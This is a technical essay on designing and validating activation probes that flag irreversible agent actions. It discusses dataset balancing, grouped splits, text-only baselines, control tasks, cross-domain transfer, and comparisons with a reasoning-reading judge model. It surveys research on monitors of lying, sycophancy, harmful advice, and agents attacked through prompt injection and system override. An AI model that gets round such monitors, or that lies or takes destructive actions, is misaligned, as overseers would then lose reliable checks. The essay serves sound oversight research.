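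A word-count classifier trained on the same instructions would have shown how much of the score the text alone could explain, but the first version doesn't report one for these pairs. Four of the five alternatives it tests, including a support vector machine and a small neural network, use the model's activations. The fifth, Llama Guard, is a content filter that uses only text. It accepted every instruction, so the risky ones evidently don't resemble the policy violations it is meant to detect. But it wasn't trained on these pairs, so its failure doesn't show that their words were uninformative.

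Removing harm keywords doesn't stop a classifier from relying on wording, because a word can predict the label without being alarming. For example, an invented pair might be "put the ceramic bowl in the microwave" and "put the steel bowl in the microwave". Neither material is a harm keyword, but if "steel" appears mostly in risky microwave instructions, a classifier can learn to flag it without representing anything about sparks. Matching the pairs closely makes this easier to learn, because only the few words that differ within a pair distinguish the safe instruction from the risky one. Wang and colleagues kept each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets, but they didn't hold out whole families of risk. With ten balanced families and five-fold testing, the probe would have trained on roughly 80 other pairs from the same family as each test pair.

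Wang and colleagues address this problem in their revised version, which refers to "shortcut-prone paired templates". On SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks, a word-count classifier reached 79.8% accuracy, against 86.2% for PRISM on the 3B model. They then built a new set in which danger depends on which object the robot puts in which place. Each object and each place appears about equally often in safe and dangerous instructions. On the full pool of 10,000 instructions, the word-count classifier scored an AUROC of 0.497, no better than chance. PRISM scored 0.718 on combinations of object and place absent from its training data.

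The score of 0.718 is far below the 1.000 that PRISM scored on the original pairs. Some of the difference probably comes from the lost word cues, but the new task may also be harder. The better comparison is with a control, where the same method scored 0.398 on labels that had the same balance but no physical basis. The balance itself can push a score below 0.5. If a steel bowl is dangerous in half its places, holding out one dangerous combination leaves mostly safe ones in the training data, so a probe that uses only the object will predict "safe" and be wrong. The result is therefore decent evidence that the activations combine object and place in a way that tracks danger.

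### Making the label depend on a match

The same construction prevents the word "backup" from predicting the label. In this proposed design, every prompt mentions a backup, and the label depends on whether the backup covers the file that the agent deletes.

| Documentation | Agent deletes `ledger.csv` | Agent deletes `orders.csv` |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly copies include `ledger.csv` but not `orders.csv` | reversible | irreversible |
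| Nightly copies include `orders.csv` but not `ledger.csv` | irreversible | reversible |

Suppose a text classifier adds up separate contributions from the documentation and the command. Call the contributions of the two documents a₁ and a₂, and those of the two commands b₁ and b₂. The irreversible prompts score a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, and the reversible ones score a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Subtracting each reversible score from each irreversible score gives four differences:

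b₂ − b₁, a₁ − a₂, a₂ − a₁, b₁ − b₂

The first and last are opposites, and so are the middle two. For every comparison in which the irreversible prompt scores higher, there is another in which it scores lower, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Accuracy is less reliable, because a well-placed cut-off can classify three of the four cells correctly. A linear probe on the activations can achieve an AUROC above 0.5 only if the model has already combined the documentation with the command.

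A probe that responds to the combination may still not represent irreversibility, because it could be detecting that the deleted file is the one named after "but not". Researchers can check this by replacing the nightly copies with nightly virus scans, which don't affect whether anyone can recover the file. If the probe's scores follow the same pattern, it has learned whether a file is covered by a process, regardless of whether that process makes the file recoverable. Researchers should also vary the route to recovery, using version histories and retention periods, for example. Writing each of the four prompts once with an alarming command and once with a bland one gives eight versions per template and completes the two-by-two design of consequence and wording.

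### Splitting the data

Suppose a researcher writes 50 templates with eight versions each, and randomly assigns each of the 400 prompts to the test set with a probability of 20%. The chance that none of a test prompt's seven other versions lands in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000. Almost every test prompt then has a near-copy in the training data, and a probe can score well by detecting the template.

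The train-test split should therefore assign whole templates, keeping every pair, paraphrase and translation on the same side as its original. Forty templates give 320 training prompts, and the other ten give 80 test prompts. Choo and colleagues split their scenarios this way, with eight versions of each, and also reserve five of their 25 domains for testing. Keeping all eight versions of a template together preserves the balance on both sides, which avoids the misleading below-chance scores that holding out combinations can produce.

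Tools and file names also need separate training and test pools, because they recur across templates. A probe trained on `shred` only in irreversible prompts will still associate the word with irreversibility in a new template. The easiest approach is to divide the tools and names before generating any prompts, then fill each set of templates from its own pool. Near-duplicates such as `ledger.csv` and `ledger_old.csv`, or `delete_volume` and `volumeDelete`, belong in the same pool because they share most of their tokens. A different model, or a person, should write the test templates so that one writer's habits don't appear in both sets.

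A grouped split leaves fewer independent observations than prompts. Eighty test prompts from ten templates may carry little more information than ten independent prompts. For prompts that belong to scenarios, Choo and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios. When the versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, this gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

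## Training a probe and comparing it with text-only baselines

After splitting the templates into 40 for training and 10 for testing, a researcher can train the probe. Fitting it is routine, and mistakes usually come from related choices, such as which token to read, which layer to use and how often to evaluate on the test set.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a token between the documentation and the command at which to read the activations. It should be the same token in every prompt, so that the token itself carries no information about the label. Many models open a tool call with a fixed marker, which suits this purpose.

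If the model reasons in writing first, the marker comes after that reasoning, and the probe may simply recover what the model has just written. Mendi and Bent (2026) warn about this in *Why2Speak*, a study of when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. A researcher can also record activations just before the reasoning begins and report the results from both positions.

The second step is to run every prompt through the model and store the activation at the chosen token for many layers. A high probe score at an early layer doesn't show that the model has a deep understanding of the prompt. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a probe distinguished requests for execution from requests for analysis at layer 1 with an AUROC above 0.9, but a clear preference for starting a tool call appeared only at layer 27.

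Third, the researcher standardises the activations, subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training prompts alone. A regularised logistic regression then chooses the weights w and the number b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for an irreversible action and 0 for a reversible one, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to "irreversible". The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. Without that term, a probe with 4,096 weights and only 320 training prompts could usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone had assigned them at random. A larger λ pushes the probe towards patterns that many prompts share.

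Fourth, the researcher chooses the layer and λ by grouped cross-validation. The researcher divides the 40 training templates into five groups of eight, trains on four groups, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been used for scoring once. With 22 layers and five values of λ, this takes 550 fits across 110 combinations, and the researcher selects the combination with the best average score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) similarly groups by question, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

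Choosing the layer on the test set would inflate the probe's AUROC. Suppose 22 layers are equally good and each test AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 22 AUROCs will then overstate that layer's true AUROC by nearly 0.06 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always favours the probe.

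Finally, the researcher refits the probe on all 320 training prompts with the chosen settings, evaluates it once on the test set, and reports the score for each combination of wording and consequence. If the researcher changes the method in response to these scores and tests again, they have used the test set for tuning and need test prompts from new templates to get an unbiased estimate.

### Building the text-only baseline

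The text-only classifier should use the same training and test split as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* turns each prompt into a list of word counts, using TF-IDF to give common words less weight and rare words more. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The paper repeats this with adjacent word pairs and with sequences of three to five characters, tries prompt length alone, and uses the best of these as the baseline. Character sequences are especially useful for agents because names like `delete_volume` and `deleted_volumes` have most of these sequences in common.

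*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label, and it reports the margin over the stronger of the two. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe for sycophantic answers from Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), however, found that word statistics were significantly worse than the probe at detecting high-stakes conversations.

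Retraining the probe on shuffled labels helps check for software errors, but it doesn't replace a text baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to recognise ten emotions, and it was right 63.6% of the time. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, about chance. But a word-count classifier reached 54.6%, so wording alone could have accounted for most of the probe's success.

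If the word-count classifier scores 0.65 on the balanced dataset instead of about 0.5, the prompts still contain a cue, and the researcher should find it before interpreting the probe. Even if the classifier scores 0.5, a language model reading the whole context might match or beat the probe, since the agent computed its activations from that same text. That would only show that another model can work out the answer too, which isn't evidence against the agent having an abstract representation of irreversibility.

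### Control tasks and selectivity

The worry that a probe learns a task by itself, with little help from the model, predates research on agents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a *control task*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it for every occurrence, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in English grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

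selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy shows less about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe's 71.2% on the control task still reflects a lot of memorising.

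In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. They suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer. A probe for irreversibility could similarly do well at an early layer by recognising commands.

Others have disputed how to build and interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether such a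 score comes from the probe alone. This doubt seems justified, since activations contain a lot of information about which word the model has read.

As a control task for agents, a researcher could assign each tool name a random label and keep it the same across all prompts. A probe that learns these labels well can identify tools, and it might score well on irreversibility just by doing that. This check only works if the same tools appear in the training and test sets, because a probe can't learn the random label of a tool that is missing from its training data. If the two sets use separate tools, memorised names are of little use at test time, so the split already prevents much of the memorisation that the control task is meant to detect.

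### Predicting file overwrites in GLM-5.3-Flash

Sarfati's September 2026 report for Goodfire, an interpretability company, applies this procedure to a real coding agent. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active for each token. It worked on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects, with up to 40 tool calls per episode. In 200 episodes the agent was prompted to fix the bug, and in another 100 it was prompted only to diagnose the bug and forbidden to change existing files.

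The agent, whose only tool was a bash command line, made 7,914 calls, and the comparison of file hashes labelled 546 of them as overwrites. Python scripts made 496 of the overwrites, but only 12.8% of the calls that ran Python changed an existing file. The type of command was therefore a weak predictor, and Sarfati removed most of its remaining predictive value by pairing 544 of the overwrites with benign calls that used the same mechanism. The two calls in each pair came from different episodes and roughly matched in prompt length and in how far the episode had progressed. The probe had to distinguish a Python script that changes a project file from one that doesn't, which is much harder than distinguishing a script from a `grep`.

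Sarfati recorded activations from 22 layers at the marker that opens the tool call, before the model had written the tool's name or any of the command. Sarfati chose layer 35 by cross-validation on eight repositories, grouped by repository, then tested the probe once on 350 matched calls from the four test repositories. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.9859 (interval 0.9736 to 0.9958) and ranked the overwrite above its partner in 97.7% of the pairs.

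| What produced the score | Test calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | all 350 | 0.9859 |
| Text classifier reading the finished command | all 350 | 0.9662 |
| Probe trained only to tell Python from other commands | all 350 | 0.6545 |
| Step of the episode, prompt length and presence of reasoning | all 350 | 0.5763 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels, mean of ten runs | all 350 | 0.4938 |
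| Activation probe | 156 with written reasoning | 0.9942 |
| Language model judging the reasoning | 156 with written reasoning | 0.8930 |
| Word-count classifier on the reasoning | 156 with written reasoning | 0.8925 |
| Activation probe | 194 without written reasoning | 0.9783 |

The command-type control is the most useful of these checks. Its score of 0.6545 is a little above chance, so the direction that separates Python from other commands carries some information about overwrites. But when Sarfati removed that direction's contribution from the main probe's score, the AUROC only fell to 0.9761. The mean for shuffled labels doesn't show how much chance results can vary. Sarfati also shuffled the activations in ten runs, and two of these reached 0.6256 and 0.6446, so a probe for irreversibility that scored 0.63 on a test set of this size would be hard to distinguish from luck.

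The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received a short description of the setting and the agent's reasoning, and estimated the probability that the next command would change an existing file. It did no better than counting words. However, neither the judge nor the word-count baseline saw the earlier turns of the episode, whereas the agent's activations can reflect everything it has read and written. If the agent had announced a turn earlier that it was about to apply a fix, only the probe had access to that information. The probe therefore beats reading the current reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors agents that way, but a reader of the full transcript might have done considerably better than 0.893.

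Sarfati also reports that, at a threshold where 1.1% of benign calls raise a false alarm, the probe catches 96.9% of the overwrites and the judge catches 9.4%. Only 92 benign calls had reasoning, so 1.1% is a single call. The judge gave several benign calls a probability of 90% or more, typically because the agent planned an edit that then failed or affected a file outside the project. Allowing only one false alarm means setting the threshold above nearly all of these scores, which greatly lowers the judge's catch rate, so the AUROCs are a fairer comparison.

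### The probe that had learned the choice of tool

An earlier version of the experiment produced a similar score, but the probe could have achieved it largely by detecting which tool the agent was about to use. The agent had a dedicated `edit_file` tool as well as bash, and it used `edit_file` for 561 of its 579 overwrites. The first probe scored 0.9807 on 273 held-out calls, while a scorer that knew only which of the two tools came next reached 0.9590 on the same calls.

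Only 18 overwrites went through bash. The probe ranked these above benign bash calls with an AUROC of 0.9679. This seems to support the probe, since both groups used the same tool, but the direction that separates the two tools still scored 0.9189 on these calls. After Sarfati removed that direction's contribution, the probe's AUROC was 0.8753. That is well above chance, though 18 positive cases are too few for much confidence. Sarfati then removed the edit tool and collected new data.

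The first probe had also detected something about overwriting, since it scored 0.9401 when applied unchanged to the later matched test set. The original score of 0.9807 couldn't show this, because a probe that detected only the tool would have scored about the same.

Activations before a call probably often reveal which tool is coming. *SPORK* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, forced Qwen3-32B to begin a tool call right after its first token of output. The model named the same tool as it did without forcing in 74.6 to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but gave exactly the same arguments in only 7.6 to 83.9%. If `archive.finalize()` is always irreversible in a dataset and `archive.list()` is always reversible, a probe could therefore predict reversibility from the tool alone, repeating the first experiment's mistake. Swapping the descriptions, as with `vost` and `merrin`,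 prevents this. The performance of a scorer that knows only the next tool is also worth reporting.

### What the probe's errors reveal

Sarfati set the probe's threshold to flag 90% of the training overwrites. In the test repositories, the probe flagged 166 of 177 overwrites and 5 of 175 matched benign calls.

The most revealing cases were edits to files that the agent had created earlier in the episode. The labelling rule counts these edits as benign because the files didn't exist at the start, but the probe flagged 24 of 40. It seems to have learned to detect edits to any existing file, whoever created it. That is close to what most people mean by overwriting, but it doesn't separate the agent's own files from those that existed at the start, a distinction the rule included to protect other people's work.

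This fits the probe's other errors. It flagged edits that failed and missed indirect overwrites, which suggests that it tracks the agent's intention to edit an existing file. The missed overwrites included the `git stash`, a code generator that rewrote files, and a script that the agent had saved several turns earlier.

An irreversibility probe could fail in the same way, and the dangerous failures would be in cases where the loss is indirect. For example, an agent may run a command that triggers a clean-up job, which deletes the only copy of a file, even though the agent never intended to delete anything. Whether a probe detects this depends on whether the model has worked out that the command leads to the deletion.

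### Why the overwrite result isn't a result about irreversibility

The overwrites in this study were permitted, since the agent was supposed to edit the files. They were also usually recoverable, because each repository started from a fixed commit and Git could restore the originals. The study therefore doesn't compare reversible losses with irreversible ones.

It doesn't test avoidance either. When the prompt forbade changes, the agent made none in 2,110 calls, nor in 2,864 calls in the earlier collection, so there were no forbidden overwrites to compare with permitted ones. The probe predicts what the agent is about to do in episodes where the agent had no reason to hold back. The evidence also comes from one company's report on one model doing one kind of task.

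The design could be adapted fairly easily so that every call overwrites a file. Half the calls would overwrite files that Git can restore, and the other half would overwrite the only copy of an untracked file. The command, the tool and the intention to edit would be the same in both halves. Sarfati's probe should score about 0.5 on this comparison and would make a good baseline. A new probe that scored well above that would have to be using something other than the intention to edit.

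### A decision is not the reason for it

Even with that design, a probe trained on irreversibility could detect the agent's decision to hold back without detecting the reason for it. A cautious agent will tend to hold back before irreversible calls and go ahead with reversible ones, and its activations just before the call may encode that decision.

Suppose an agent declines 80 of 100 irreversible actions and 10 of 100 reversible ones. A probe that detects only whether the agent is about to decline would distinguish the two kinds of action with an AUROC of 0.85. Its score would be the same whether the agent declined because of an alarming word, a missing permission or an actual estimate of whether the action could be undone.

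In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks for deciding whether to call a tool. They used a linear probe on the activations just before the first token of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The predictions weakened early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

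Some of this may come from the text, because some prompts in one of the benchmarks offer no tools and others offer only tools that can't do what the user wants. A word-count classifier might therefore predict many of the decisions too. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent compared conversations of the same type. A probe on Qwen3-8B before its reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.664 whether the model would speak, against 0.631 for a text-only classifier. The probe's score stayed near that level through three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. The decision evidently doesn't always precede the reasoning, so researchers have to measure when it appears for each model and task.

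Steering gives stronger evidence that the early signal affects the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from these activations and used it to steer the models towards or away from a tool call. At the highest strength, with reasoning switched on, this reversed the decision in 11 to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was towards or away from the call. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. This is a much cleaner control than in Zenity Labs' blackmail test, where a random direction produced most of the effect.

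But the steering changed the decision, and the model then generated reasons for it. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model responded that it couldn't play music. With steering towards a tool call, it generated a justification and set the volume to 100. A direction that makes an agent hold back could affect destructive calls just as strongly without containing any information about permanence. A change in how often the agent acts is therefore not enough to show that it represents irreversibility.

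The simplest safeguard is to score the probe separately on calls the agent makes and calls it declines. In the invented example, the agent takes 20 irreversible and 90 reversible actions. A probe that detects only the decision scores 0.5 within this group, while one that detects irreversibility can still rank the 20 above the 90. Some confounding may remain, because the agent may have come closer to declining the 20. Researchers can reduce it by comparing calls the agent was about equally likely to make.

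Researchers can also vary the decision independently of the consequence, for example by having the operator explicitly order half of the irreversible actions and forbid half of the reversible ones. Probing activations at an earlier token may also help. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's eventual refusal or compliance was only weakly readable through most of the prompt and became much clearer near the end. Activations taken right after the documentation, before the agent learns what the operator wants, should contain less information about the decision.

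Another option is to train two probes on the same activations, one for the reason and one for the decision. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this for tool use in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it, and trained one probe on necessity and another on whether the model called the tool. The probes could often read both properties from the activations. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the query, which suggests that the probes relied on different information.

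The angle alone is weak evidence, though. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are almost always close to a right angle, so noisy probes could look unrelated even if the underlying properties overlap. But Cheng and colleagues found substantial alignment at some earlier positions, so their method can detect overlap. A more direct check, which Sarfati used for command type, is to remove the decision probe's contribution from the irreversibility probe's score and see how much of the AUROC remains.

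If the agent reasons in writing, the probe may also be detecting the next word the agent will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and read the activations just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. In solutions that Qwen3.5-4B eventually got right, a probe correctly identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. But in a different set-up with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate.

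A high probe score might reflect a phrase the agent is about to write, such as "this can't be undone", rather than an estimate of irreversibility that will influence its choice of tool. To check this, researchers can train a second probe at the same token position to predict whether such a phrase comes next, and compare the two probes on prompts where the agent never mentions permanence.

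## Testing the probe on new commands, tools and domains

Balancing a dataset removes only the cues that its designer thought of. Even if alarming words are equally common under both labels, the irreversible shell prompts might mention disk space slightly more often, and a probe could learn that. Such leftover cues tend to be specific to one sort of task. Documentation for a payment system is unlikely to mention disk space, so a probe that relies on it should fail on payments, while a probe that tracks whether anyone can undo the action should keep working. Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of action is therefore the main test of abstraction that doesn't involve altering the model's activations. Sarfati's overwrite probe passed a mild version of this test by working on four new repositories, but the tool and the type of task stayed the same.

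### Choosing the families

A researcher might train the probe on shell deletions and test it on five other kinds of action. In each pair proposed below, the agent makes the same call and only the circumstances differ.

| Family | Call | The agent can undo it if | The agent can't undo it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | delete a file | last night's backup includes the file | the backup leaves the file out |
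| Databases | drop a table | the transaction is still open | the session commits every statement at once |
| Email | send a message | the server holds outgoing mail for ten minutes | the server delivers immediately |
| Cloud resources | delete a storage volume | the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours | the provider frees the storage at once |
| Payments | submit a transfer | the bank accepts cancellations until midnight | the bank settles within seconds |
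| Physical tasks | fasten two boards | the robot's dispenser holds screws | the dispenser holds glue |

Emails, payments and glue delete nothing, so a probe that has learned only to expect missing data should fail on those families.

The researcher chooses the layer and the regularisation strength λ by cross-validation on the shell prompts alone, because picking the layer that transfers best would amount to tuning on the test families. The researcher then applies the probe unchanged to the other families. Repeating this with each family as the training set gives a six-by-six matrix. The diagonal cells, where the probe is trained and tested on the same family, still need held-out templates, and every cell needs a text-only baseline with the same split.

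### Reading the matrix

The AUROCs below are invented and cover four of the families. Each row is one probe, trained on the family at the left. These lexical probes have found leftover cues in the wording:

| Trained on | Shell | Databases | Email | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Databases | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Email | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
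| Payments | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

These abstract probes track whether the agent can undo the action:

| Trained on | Shell | Databases | Email | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Databases | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Email | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Payments | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

On the diagonals, the lexical probes average 0.95 and the abstract ones 0.92, so testing only within families would favour the lexical probes. Off the diagonals, the lexical probes average 0.57 and the abstract ones 0.82. The lexical probes still reach 0.71 and 0.74 between shell and databases, whose manuals share a lot of vocabulary. A text-only classifier would probably do about as well there, so those two cells would be weak evidence of abstraction. Shell and payments share much less vocabulary, so transfer between them is a harder test.

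Perfect transfer scores between families can mislead if all the families share a format. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to distinguish a model's lies from its honest answers about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each domain. The probes scored 1.000 on all six transfers from one domain to another. The paper warns that they may have learned surface structure common to all three domains, and leaves testing on other formats to future work. An irreversibility dataset should therefore vary both the prompt layout and the tools between families.

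Each cell of the matrix should report both AUROC and accuracy. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which tests probes on datasets they weren't trained on, attributes some near-total failures to a probe's scores all shifting up or down together. Such a shift ruins accuracy at the old cut-off but doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. A shift can't explain every failure, though. In *False Sense of Security*, a probe for malicious requests was 99.4% accurate on familiar data, but on new data it flagged none of the malicious requests in one dataset and 10.2% of the harmless requests in another. A cut-off low enough to catch any of those malicious requests would still have flagged at least a tenth of the harmless ones.

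### Comparing the directions

If two probes track the same property, their weight vectors might be expected to point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·w_B) / (‖w_A‖‖w_B‖)

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared the directions that mark a model's made-up answers in different datasets, and found absolute cosines of at most 0.154, against an average of about 0.013 for random vectors. The paper offers two explanations for such low values. The datasets may contain different types of error, or their prompt templates and labelling conventions may have shaped the directions. The cosine can't show which is right.

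A low cosine can even accompany good transfer, because the formula counts every dimension equally, including those in which activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

In an invented example, two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 100 and 1. The probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. Their corrected cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because both give the same weight to the dimension that varies most.

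The corrected cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data, so it comes close to measuring transfer directly. This helps explain why, in a study of probes for true and false statements, it predicted transfer AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The corrected cosine is useful for explaining why two probes with dissimilar weights both work, but it shouldn't count as evidence for a shared concept independent of the transfer results.

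### Predicting whether a model will continue harmful advice

Zenity Labs trained a probe to predict whether a model would continue harmful advice. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80, but showed no positive transfer in five of the six pairings of medicine, law and security. Zenity describes the experiment in a blog post that accompanies a paper at an ICML workshop, *Agents in the Wild*. It concludes that a detector needs data from the customer's own agent, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest because it sells security monitoring for agents.

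Each of the 500 examples paired a reasonable question with a subtly harmful answer, such as a dangerous multi-day water fast for someone who wants to lose weight. The researchers inserted the first 15, 25, 40 or 55% of the answer and recorded the activation at the last inserted token. A baseline that always predicted the model would correct itself would have been right about 76% of the time, and the best probe was only about five percentage points more accurate.

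Zenity Labs blames the topic, which a classifier could identify almost perfectly from the same activations. This could explain the overall score, because if the model corrected itself more often in security than in medicine, a probe could predict part of the outcome from the topic alone. But it doesn't fully explain the failed transfer, since a probe trained only on medical examples can't learn the difference between medicine and law. Those probes must have relied on something narrower or had too little data. If the continuations were spread evenly, each topic had only about 40, which is very few for fitting thousands of weights.

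### What failed transfer can mean

If a probe works on shell deletions but fails on payments, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have no general concept of irreversibility. It may represent irreversibility differently in each domain. Or it may have a general representation that the probe missed because it learned an easier cue from the shell data.

*False Sense of Security* kept the phrasing of malicious requests but replaced the harmful content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Its probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions. They had learned the phrasing, which was an easier cue than harm, so their failure on new datasets didn't show that the models lacked a concept of harm.

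Ying and colleagues argue that researchers too readily treat failed transfer as proof that no general direction exists. Their probes transferred well between five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. One direction can therefore work for every domain, but the model may not have a single concept of truth, because the probe might be adding up several narrow directions. Ying and colleagues also consider this possible.

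A stricter test is to leave one family out of training and test the probe on it. If the shell probe fails on payments but a probe trained on all five other families succeeds, there was probably a general direction that the shell probe missed. If the five-family probe also fails, the researcher can train one on payments. If that probe succeeds and clearly beats a text-only baseline, this suggests that the model has a separate representation for payments. If it fails, the model may not have worked out whether it can cancel the payment. Asking the model directly in a separate run would help to check this.

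The wording of the prompt can also affect transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred weakly to factual ones until the prompt told the model to assess truth, which raised the AUROC to 0.96. Telling an agent to consider whether it can undo each action might also improve transfer. But the test would then measure what the model computes when asked to consider this, which may differ from what it computes when it is only given a task.

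### Tool errors under attack

Probes can also fail to transfer when the tools stay the same but the circumstances change. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. They trained probes on ordinary runs to predict whether the next tool call would differ from the benchmark's reference answer. They then tested the probes on held-out tasks, both in ordinary runs and under attack by prompt injection (instructions hidden in data), system override and tool poisoning.

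The table gives the AUROC of each probe, with the AUROC of entropy in brackets. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens of the tool call.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.621 (0.799) | 0.695 (0.736) | 0.699 (0.718) |
| Prompt injection | 0.642 (0.819) | 0.702 (0.763) | 0.676 (0.723) |
| System override | 0.575 (0.782) | 0.431 (0.758) | 0.621 (0.711) |
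| Tool poisoning | 0.642 (0.799) | 0.731 (0.759) | 0.711 (0.733) |

The probes did not do very well in ordinary runs, and they did about the same under prompt injection and tool poisoning. Under system override, all three got worse, and the one for Qwen2.5-14B fell below chance. Entropy could still detect errors in that case, scoring 0.758. After correction for multiple testing, only six of 72 comparisons between the probes and simpler measures were significant. All six came from Qwen2.5-14B under system override and favoured the simpler measure. Entropy has an advantage because it uses the tool call that the model has written, while the probe uses the activation from before the call begins.

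Bhandari and Lingthep don't know why the probe failed under system override. One guess is that mistakes in ordinary runs reflect confusion, while those under system override come from following the wrong instruction. Their labels mark whether a call was correct, and a correct call can still be irreversible. An irreversibility probe also needs to be tested with prompts that pressure the agent towards a destructive call, because a monitor is most useful in those situations.

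### Separating structure from surface values

A researcher can also keep the domain fixed and change only surface details to check that the probe ignores them. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, did this for a different abstract property, whether one tool call uses the output of an earlier one, as when an agent looks up a customer's ID and then uses it to retrieve an order. On 1,129 pairs of calls from a simulated shop, their probe detected these dependencies with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 from the order of the calls alone and 0.830 from a classifier that also used tool names and overlapping text.

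To see whether the probe tracked the dependencies or the particular IDs, the researchers replayed 185 fixed sequences of calls from a second benchmark and edited one tool's response in each. Swapping a value for another of the same type barely changed the probe's output (d = 0.02, where d is the average change divided by its standard deviation). Emptying the response changed the output much more (d = 0.70). This suggests the probe doesn't depend on specific values, but part of the difference may come from the size of the edit, since emptying a response is a much bigger edit than swapping one value.

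For irreversibility, the surface edit could rename `ledger.csv` throughout the prompt, and the structural edit could change which file the backup covers. Both edits replace one file name with another, so they can be about the same size. An abstract probe should respond only to the structural edit.

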